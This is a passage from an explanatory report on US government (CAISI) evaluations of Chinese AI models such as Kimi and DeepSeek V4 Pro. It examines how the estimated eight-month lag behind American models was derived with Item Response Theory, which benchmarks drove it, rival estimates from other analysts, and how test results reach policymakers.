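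The censorship result was more striking than V3.1's, although the scores aren't comparable with September's because CAISI had added questions and talking points. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7% in English, and Kimi was hardly censored in Spanish or Arabic.

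Slanted training data could explain part of this difference, as with the American models that Osmonbekov describes. Moonshot may also have focused on censoring answers in Chinese, the language that Chinese regulators and most Chinese customers would use. Whatever the cause, a test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship, and a test in Chinese alone would have misled American buyers about what the model was like to use.

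Few people had adopted Kimi so far. A month after release, it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. These ratios imply that gpt-oss had more than twice R1's downloads in its first month, which makes the 1,000% figure from September somewhat less striking. Kimi was the better model on nearly every test yet had far fewer downloads, so most downloaders clearly weren't choosing by capability.

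CAISI nevertheless saw Kimi as a sign of "growing depth in the PRC's AI sector", with more Chinese companies building models that match the best in China and the best open-weight models anywhere. This differs from the catching up that Lutnick had dismissed, because a country can gain strong developers without getting any closer to the leader. But American officials could no longer follow China's progress by watching DeepSeek alone, and trouble at one company, for example over smuggled chips, would do less to hold back the others.

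## May 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro and the estimate of an eight-month lag

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on April 24, 2026, one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. CAISI published its evaluation a week later. It called V4 Pro the most capable PRC model it had tested and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, NIST reported. The eight-month figure is easier to remember and repeat than September's long list of scores. But CAISI had to make several choices to convert test answers into months, and some of those choices greatly affect the estimate.

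### From test answers to one score

The obvious way to sum up a model's results is to average its percentages. This works badly because some benchmarks are much harder than others, and because old and new models have often taken different ones. Exam boards have the same trouble with students who sit different papers. One solution is Item Response Theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version, which has one parameter per task:

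p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The further ability exceeds difficulty, the closer p gets to 1.

CAISI infers θ and δ, which cannot be observed directly, from a large grid with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a success or failure wherever a model has tried a task. A computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit this grid. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ. Two models with no tests in common can still get comparable scores, as long as other models have taken both sets of tests.

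Only differences between scores are meaningful, since adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities the same. CAISI reports abilities in points similar to chess Elo ratings, and an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. (The odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1.) CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999, and V4 Pro at 800.

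On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher, so its odds on the same task are 10^(199/400), or about 3.1 to 1, and it succeeds about 76% of the time. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher, so its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, and it succeeds about 93% of the time.

Benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so a 460-point gap doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 scores 93% on a benchmark where V4 Pro scores 50%. Suppose half the tasks have a difficulty of 400 and the other half 1200. V4 Pro would solve 91% of the easy tasks and 9% of the hard ones, or 50% overall. GPT-5.5 would solve 99% and 59%, or 79% overall. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Estimating the gap from benchmark percentages will therefore usually give a figure below 460 points.

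NIST favors explicit statistical models of this kind. In a separate report on benchmarking, it applied a related method to 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that the method measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler approaches. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar method for placing models and benchmarks on one scale. The research group Epoch AI uses that method for its index.

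But IRT comes from human exams, and Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks often produce different data, with few test-takers, very many questions and a lopsided spread of abilities. CAISI had 35 models, and more than 900 tasks in five of its benchmarks alone. It therefore had to estimate each task's difficulty from at most 35 models, whereas an exam board might have thousands of students. The models' scores are more reliable because each depends on hundreds of answers.

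### Weights and budgets

CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. Without this weighting, benchmarks with more tasks would count for more in the calculation. CAISI's version of SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, has 489 tasks, while the mathematics contest OTIS-AIME has 30.

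It also limited how much work a model could put into a task. In the agent tests, all the models used the same software, a simple loop in which the model thinks, takes an action and sees the result. The budget per task was 1 million "weighted tokens" for two of the benchmarks and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, gives the formula for weighted tokens. Tokens that the model writes count in full. Each token it reads counts 23% the first time it is read, plus 2% every time, including the first. The repeats add up because an agent rereads its whole transcript before each step. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 different ones, and reads 20 million in total, including repeats, uses 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 692,000 weighted tokens, which is over the limit for SWE-Bench Verified.

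Fixed budgets prevent a model from outscoring others just by running ten times as long. They may also lower the score of a model that is slow but so cheap that its users wouldn't mind running it longer.

### From a score to eight months

CAISI calculated its scores from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and plotted them against the models' release dates. Under the rules in the July report, a model belongs to its country's frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from that country. CAISI used least squares to fit one straight line to the American frontier models and another to the Chinese ones. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, which CAISI put at roughly eight months.

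Comparing release dates gives a similar estimate without trend lines. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released on August 7, 2025. V4 Pro came out on April 24, 2026, eight months and 17 days later.

Estimating the lag by matching two models makes it jump, because new American records come at irregular intervals. If V4 Pro had been good enough to match GPT-5.2, from December 2025, its lag would have been between four and five months. The lines smooth out such jumps, but if they aren't parallel, the lag depends on where one measures it. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, which an independent index did not show.

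CAISI gives V4 Pro's score as 800 ± 28, with 95% confidence, but doesn't convert the margin of error into months. If V4 Pro matched GPT-5, then GPT-5 also scored about 800. GPT-5.5 came out on April 23, 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5, and scored 1260. American models therefore gained about 460 points in that time, or 54 a month, which makes the margin of error roughly two weeks either way.

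The gains weren't steady. Opus 4.6 had reached 999 by February, so the first 199 points took about six months, or 33 points a month. At that pace, 28 points are worth between three and four weeks. If the error in GPT-5's score is as large as the error in V4 Pro's, the error in the difference between them is about 40 points (28 × √2), which is three to five weeks. The true lag could therefore be anywhere from about seven to ten months if these benchmarks are the right ones to use, and the choice of benchmarks probably matters more than the statistical error.

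### Three benchmarks with large gaps

CAISI reported nine benchmarks for V4 Pro. The scores are percentages, and the last column gives V4 Pro's distance from GPT-5.5 in percentage points:

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly imputed) | 39 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 7 |
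| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 34 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 5 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 3 |

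On six of the nine benchmarks, V4 Pro was within seven points of the best American model in the table. It nearly matched the best American model in mathematics and beat Opus 4.6 on all three contests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was one point behind Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.5 made less than half as many mistakes as either model.

On the other three, it was 33 to 39 points behind. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges that CAISI drew from a training platform at Arizona State University. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used puzzles that the foundation doesn't publish, though a few outside parties may have seen them.

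CAISI built PortBench and keeps it unpublished. A model has to rewrite a working command-line tool, a small program that people operate by typing, in another programming language. CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version and reports the share it passes. This takes much longer than fixing one bug, since the model has to reproduce everything the original program does. A rewritten tool can pass 60% of its tests, but the IRT formula only handles success or failure. CAISI doesn't explain how it converted partial scores into successes and failures, but in May it promised a fuller account of its methods.

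Counting only the nine benchmarks in the table, the equal weighting gives these three benchmarks half of the total weight. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each carry a fifth because they were the only benchmarks for V4 Pro in hacking and abstract reasoning, respectively. PortBench carries a tenth, and each mathematics contest carries less than 7%.

In practice they probably count for even more, because under IRT, a model's success on a task it is nearly certain to solve provides hardly any information about its ability. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success, so a task with a 97% chance provides about a ninth as much as one with a 50% chance. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% in all three mathematics contests, so these results could hardly have raised its IRT score.

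The estimated lag is eight months rather than three almost entirely because of three benchmarks, which test hacking, porting software and abstract puzzles. Of the other six, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four, lost by one point on GPQA-Diamond and lost by five on SWE-Bench Verified. Judged on those six alone, it would have looked about as good as Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old.

The three still deserve attention. The mathematics contests had become too easy to reveal a large gap, and a government worried about foreign hackers has good reason to care more about hacking than about contest mathematics. But V4 Pro's results fit poorly with the idea of a single ability. According to the IRT formula, a model 199 points ahead should have better odds on every task. If all the problems on SMT 2025 were equally hard, V4 Pro's 96% would imply almost 99% for Opus 4.6, which actually scored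 94%.

The hacking result is also the least certain of the nine. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and used IRT to impute the rest. In effect, it estimated V4 Pro's ability from the challenges it ran, calculated the model's chance on each of the others, and combined these into the 32%. That's reasonable if the same challenges are hard for V4 Pro as for other models. CAISI didn't say how many challenges it ran, and when it listed the 32% again in July, it left out the margin of error, which it gave for nearly every other score. IRT can work with gaps, so the missing challenges needn't have distorted the 800, but a fifth of the weight then comes from part of one benchmark.

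### DeepSeek's own figures

V4 Pro looked better in the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It solved 80.6% of SWE-Bench Verified, against 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Its programming-contest rating was slightly above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (3206 against 3168), and its GPQA-Diamond score was within three points of both models' scores. It compared less well on some other tests, including Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it solved 38% and GPT-5.4 solved 54%. CAISI concluded that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it about two months behind.

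CAISI inferred the two-month lag from DeepSeek's scores. The company itself wrote that V4 Pro fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, suggesting a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". The upper end of that estimate is only two months short of CAISI's eight, so DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed much less than the two-month and eight-month figures suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites the company's admission and contrasts the muted reaction to V4 with the alarm over R1.

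The remaining disagreement is mostly about which tests to use. A developer can run many benchmarks and publish only the good results. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than selecting them based on results. This is an important protection, because anyone who picks tests after seeing the scores can get almost any lag they want. It protects less against a suite that was unfavorable to DeepSeek from the start. CAISI had known since September that DeepSeek's models were weak at hacking, and it gave hacking a fifth of the weight. CAISI also changes the suite between evaluations. By July, it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and no longer tested abstract reasoning.

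The commitment also didn't cover CAISI's chart comparing the two sets of tests. One half shows benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, on which V4 Pro roughly matches American models. The other half, according to its caption, shows benchmarks from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". DeepSeek didn't report the three mathematics contests either, and V4 Pro did very well on them, but someone who looked only at this chart would think it did badly on every test DeepSeek hadn't chosen.

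PortBench, which is unpublished, seems to be harder than the public SWE-Bench Verified for models of V4 Pro's level. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench and 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 41% and 73%. The lower PortBench scores could also mean that both companies trained their models on the public tests, but that seems less likely. The gap in hacking can't be explained by an unpublished test, because CAISI describes CTF-Archive as a public benchmark.

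Differences in setup could explain a little of the disagreement. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and the highest reasoning effort. To check its installation, it repeated GPQA-Diamond and got 90%, the same as DeepSeek. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so the check couldn't reveal problems with the agent software.

On SWE-Bench Verified, which does need agent software, CAISI's score for V4 Pro was nearly seven points below DeepSeek's, while its score for Opus 4.6 was only about two points below the one in DeepSeek's table. As in 2025, the software and the token budget may explain part of the gap, since DeepSeek had used its own agent software and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI's setup may have suited V4 Pro a bit less well than Opus 4.6, but V4 Pro's score has a margin of ±2.8 points, so some of the difference could be chance.

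### V4 Pro becomes the cheaper model

In September 2025, CAISI had found an American model that cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar results, as NIST reported. But seven months later, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

To choose the American model for this comparison, CAISI excluded any that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It had scored 749 ± 46, close enough to V4 Pro's 800 that the two may be equally capable. The price rule could have excluded a good competitor, though, because a model with a higher price per token can still cost less per task if it uses fewer tokens.

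The two developers charged these prices per million tokens:

| | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reading new text | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Rereading stored text | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Writing | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new text but about a fifth as much for rereading. The lower rereading price helps reduce the cost of running agents, which reread a lot of text. If both models used the same number of tokens, a job with 100,000 tokens of new text, 2 million tokens of rereading and 50,000 tokens of writing would cost about 38 cents with V4 Pro and 45 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro may have needed more tokens on the two benchmarks where it was more expensive.

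CAISI averaged the cost over tasks that both models had solved, so the cost of failed attempts didn't count. It left out PortBench because the method couldn't yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

It's hard to say how much cheaper DeepSeek had become since 2025. The earlier figure was an average over 13 benchmarks, while the new one is a count across seven, with no average. CAISI had also switched the American model from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.4 mini, for which OpenAI charged considerably more, so some of the change came from an American price rise. The Decoder suggested that price might start to matter more than capability, as businesses settle for a model that is good enough.

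But an American business that runs V4 Pro itself won't necessarily get these savings. CAISI calculated the cost from what DeepSeek charges customers to use its servers, and running a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes a lot of expensive chips.

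## Objections to the eight-month figure and rival estimates

The most specific criticism of the eight-month figure appeared on May 16, two weeks after CAISI published it. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced the gap to the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did badly. Florian Brand, who wrote most of the passage, objected that CAISI had run only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and extrapolated the rest, kept PortBench private, and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards. Nathan Lambert, the co-author, also distrusts the benchmarks but thinks closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are further ahead than Brand believes.

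### Tests that outsiders can't repeat

How CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 matters least, because it scored every model the same way. PortBench is a bigger problem, because nobody outside CAISI would find a mistake in the hidden tests that check the rewritten programs.

But PortBench is the only one of the nine benchmarks that CAISI alone can run. The unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles belong to a private foundation, which could contradict CAISI if it got very different results. The hacking challenges come from a university's platform, although anyone repeating the test would need to know which 285 CAISI picked. Without PortBench, the software engineering score would depend entirely on SWE-Bench Verified, where V4 Pro did much better. The lag would shrink somewhat, but hacking and puzzles would still make up two fifths of the weight.

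Private tests by other groups also show a long lag. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the best open models perform on private benchmarks about as well as the best closed models did eight to ten months earlier, and that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Several of the "private" benchmarks in that analysis weren't fully private, and it compares open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. Still, it makes the PortBench result look less unusual.

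A likely reason for the difference, given by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, is that developers can raise their scores on a public benchmark by training models on exercises that closely imitate it. CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench, which others could use to build a similar test and see whether V4 Pro does as badly on it.

### The government's stake in the result

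Hartford accused CAISI of political bias in September 2025. Anonymous commenters online later raised the same suspicion about its evaluation of V4 Pro, because an American agency had found American models best on tests it had partly written.

Testers can bias results without falsifying a score, because they look for a bug when a result is surprisingly low but may not bother when it is what they expected. After DeepSeek's poor hacking results in 2025, CAISI's staff would have had little reason to suspect their own software if they saw another low score.

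The best evidence against a large bias comes from DeepSeek, which had reason to understate the lag. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that in an internal evaluation of V4 Pro as an agent, the model did better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approached Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 almost seven months before V4 Pro, and Opus 4.5 exactly five months before. This evaluation therefore implies a lag of five to seven months, which isn't far from the eight-month figure.

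In a July article for Interconnects, Lambert was more worried about private interests. He wrote that many people shaping the debate had an incentive to play down open models, and gave the example of a commentator who now works at OpenAI. He proposed more government testing, independent of the companies with the most money at stake.

### Token budgets and agent software

Brand's other objection was to the simple loop and fixed token budget in CAISI's agent tests. Programmers use models in more elaborate software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and developers train their models to work in it. Brand argued that a fair comparison would give each model its preferred software and prompts. As an example of what simple setups miss, he cited Bun, a JavaScript tool that had been moved from one programming language to another with a million lines of changes, although benchmarks suggested that such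 a job was still impossible. (PortBench isn't a good target for this remark, since GPT-5.5 scored 78% on it.)

Brand is probably right that CAISI's scores understate what the models can do. But the lag would change only if better software helped one side more, and it might well help the American models more. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks. They still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. CAISI could settle this by running each model in both the simple loop and the software that suits it best, and publishing both scores.

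The token budget is more likely to have hurt V4 Pro. A token limit favors models that reason concisely, and scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 still reasoned less efficiently than American models. If V4 Pro has the same weakness, it will have run out of tokens more often.

A limit in dollars rather than tokens would have been more favorable to V4 Pro. CAISI left GPT-5.5 out of its cost comparison, and since GPT-5.5 performed better than V4 Pro, the reason must have been its higher price per token. V4 Pro could therefore have used more tokens for the same money. Which limit is right depends on the question. A criminal with $1,000 to spend cares about dollars, while someone who wants to know how advanced a laboratory is may prefer a limit in tokens.

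### Is the gap widening?

Brand and Lambert, like The Decoder, took CAISI's chart to show that China was falling further behind. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 found that the two lines on the same chart rose at about the same rate, with China six to nine months behind. NIST wrote only that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", not that the gap was widening.

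The gap can appear to be widening or narrowing because a few models determine the slopes. According to tomwong001, the Chinese line runs from DeepSeek's R1, at about 150 points in January 2025, to V4 Pro at 800, a gain of about 43 points a month. The American pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was 54 points a month, so the gap appears to widen. But if the American line ends at Opus 4.6, its pace is only 33 and China appears to be catching up.

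CAISI could still reasonably include GPT-5.5, since anyone could buy it. CAISI's fitted lines also shift less than these endpoint comparisons, though scaling01 warns that the result depends on the type of curve and that a fitted line can hide a real change in pace.

A gap can also widen in points without widening in months. Suppose China reaches every American score exactly eight months later, while American progress speeds up:

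| Month | American score | Chinese score | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 8 |
| 16 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 8 |
| 24 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 8 |

The gap in scores triples even though China stays exactly eight months behind. Anyone who drew a straight line through each country's scores would see the lines spread apart, and might conclude that the lag was growing too. AI progress has in fact sped up. Epoch AI reports that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. With an eight-month lag, 6 points a year gives a gap of 4 points, and 14 points a year gives a gap of more than 9.

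### What other people measured

DeepSeek based its estimate of a three-to-six-month lag on two American models released only seven and nine weeks before V4 Pro. V4 Pro fell short of both, so its lag had to be somewhat longer than nine weeks, but the three-to-six-month range seems to be a judgment rather than a calculation.

Epoch AI calculates its estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks with a method related to CAISI's but estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The comparison only includes models up to December 2025, before V4 Pro, and an average over three years can hide a recent change.

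A newer estimate from Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country, though it is often quoted as if it were about China. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months they had found in October 2025. They also put the gap at 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover that distance, and at 14 points a year it takes about seven. Open models therefore look closer when the gap is given as four months than when it is given as 8 points.

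Epoch AI's scores for individual models show how easily the estimated lag can change. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. That was within two points of both GPT-5 (150.0), which was eight months older, and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months older, so its lag was eight or five months depending on which of the two it was compared with. Its margin of error, from 148.4 to 159.3, also included GPT-5.5's score. CAISI had found V4 Pro about equal to GPT-5, so CAISI and Epoch disagree much more about how many months behind the best Chinese models were in April than about how good they were.

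The choice of index has an even larger effect. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that Artificial Analysis's index, the most popular ranking, combines about ten benchmarks, and complained that a single number hides which abilities are being compared. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind American models on this index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, which scaling01 considers a good guide to everyday usefulness but not to general ability. The ECI score was preliminary, and scaling01 computed it partly from results reported by Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot.

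Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. They found that the catch-up time halved with each era. In the latest, Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, overtook GPT-5.2 after six months. Brand helped choose the models and benchmarks. Three eras are a small sample for deriving a law, and their boundaries are subjective. The method also doesn't measure how far closed models have advanced in the meantime.

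| Estimate | What it measures | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | 16 benchmarks in five domains, some unpublished | Public US and PRC models | About 8 |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Its own view of V4 Pro's reasoning | V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's index (ECI) | US and Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | ECI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
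| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Open and closed models | 8 to 10 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 with US models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | ECI, preliminary | Kimi K3 with US models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match an era's first strong closed models | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 |

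Moonshot's Kimi K3 led some analysts to conclude that China was closer to the US than they had thought. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes his report, "China has caught up in frontier AI". Lambert's estimate in Interconnects fell from a disputed six to nine months to about three to five. But thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Kimi K3 was much larger than its Chinese competitors' models, and about as good as one would have predicted from earlier ones.

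Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7% in April, citing Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3% in October. These percentages compare scores and can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise. They also shrink as a test becomes too easy, even if one model still makes twice as many mistakes as the other, as on GPQA-Diamond.

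### Unreleased models

All these estimates use release dates, but a laboratory has a model before the public does. The difference can be calculated:

lag between laboratories = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

"Delay" here means the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If Chinese releases are eight months behind American ones, and the delay is four months for American companies and one month for Chinese companies, the Chinese laboratories are 11 months behind in finishing comparable models.

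The delay between finishing a model and releasing it can be long, though little is known about the delays at Chinese companies. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class. A commenter in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* guessed that Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. The thread began with the view that the gap was under two months if Mythos was excluded. The commenter put the gap at about six months with Mythos included, assuming Moonshot would match Mythos by the end of the year.

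### Chips and copies

Two countries with equally good models may get very different amounts of use from them, because the number of copies each can run depends on its chips. A model that finds software flaws is more useful to a government that can run 100,000 copies than to one that can run 10,000. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was even larger.

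Moonshot was so short of chips that it had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi K3 soon after announcing it. Lambert pointed out in Interconnects that Chinese companies have usually had fewer customers to serve, which left them a larger share of their chips for training. That would help explain how they stay within months of American companies on benchmarks with so little hardware. As they gain customers, they will have to choose between using chips to serve them and using chips to train the next model.

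### Training on American answers

Chinese developers may also owe part of their progress to American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which takes far fewer resources than working out how to produce such answers independently. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also see other reasons for their progress. Lambert thinks distillation contributed little to Kimi K3. scaling01 is less sure, and observed that Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis's index had risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. Distillation might explain the faster rise, but it might also have happened because copying a known approach is easier than inventing one.

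*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Today's lag could be eight months whichever kind predominates. The distinction matters most if American companies slow down. If they stopped for eight months and China's progress was homegrown, Chinese models would catch up by the end of the pause. If the progress came mostly from copying, Chinese developers would run out of better models to copy and might not catch up.

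### When a dangerous ability arrives

The Action Plan treated American models as a preview of what adversaries would soon have, but the eight-month lag is an average over very different subjects, so the warning for a particular ability could be shorter or longer. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind it in hacking. If a dangerous ability depended mainly on mathematics, there might be almost no warning. UK AISI later estimated the lag in hacking separately.

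The lag also measures only how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Defenders need to know how long Chinese models will take to match today's American models, which will be longer if Chinese models improve more slowly. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the first measure, but that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, until March 2027. That is a gap of 11 months, with a range of about nine to 14. The forecast assumes that the Chinese trend continues, and scaling01 had to estimate Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

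An error of even a few months can matter a great deal, because many attacks require several steps that must all succeed. Suppose an attack has 20 equally hard steps. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the whole attack 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 97% per step, it completes the attack 54% of the time. On CAISI's scale, this improvement equals about 220 points, or five months of progress at the recent Chinese pace. A defender who assumed a lag of eight months when it was really three could therefore expect an attack to succeed 12% of the time when it already succeeded 54% of the time.

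## June 2026: the reported order to stop publishing and the start of classified testing

CAISI published its eight-month figure on May 1, 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, a central role in testing AI models for hacking ability. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested.

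### How a test result reaches the president

In the best-documented route for results to reach officials, CAISI posts a public report, journalists write about it, and officials read the articles or hear about them from their staff. Details get lost along the way, but anyone can find them in the report.

Formally, results go through the director of NIST to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who can take them to the president. Lutnick must have known the DeepSeek results of September 2025, because NIST published his comments with them. There seems to be no public account of him raising any of CAISI's findings with Trump. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* names him as one of the people Trump listens to on AI, but apparently less than to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar.

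Results can also travel through the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, says that evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through its national security taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, but they cover American models, which developers often hand over with safeguards reduced or removed. For Chinese models, such joint work can only be inferred from CAISI's mandate to coordinate with these agencies. The mandate, on NIST's page, also puts CAISI in charge of "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous abilities, which suggests that other agencies lead the classified ones.

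Congress can ask for a briefing, as seven Republican senators did in August 2025, and House committees had classified briefings later in 2026.

The most detailed account of CAISI's work reaching senior officials concerns American models. In early summer 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. The tests appear to have had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle for influence among Trump's advisers. Nobody in the government is legally required to listen to CAISI, so its results may not affect decisions even when they reach the right officials.

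By November, CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and perhaps more money.

### The fight over who should test

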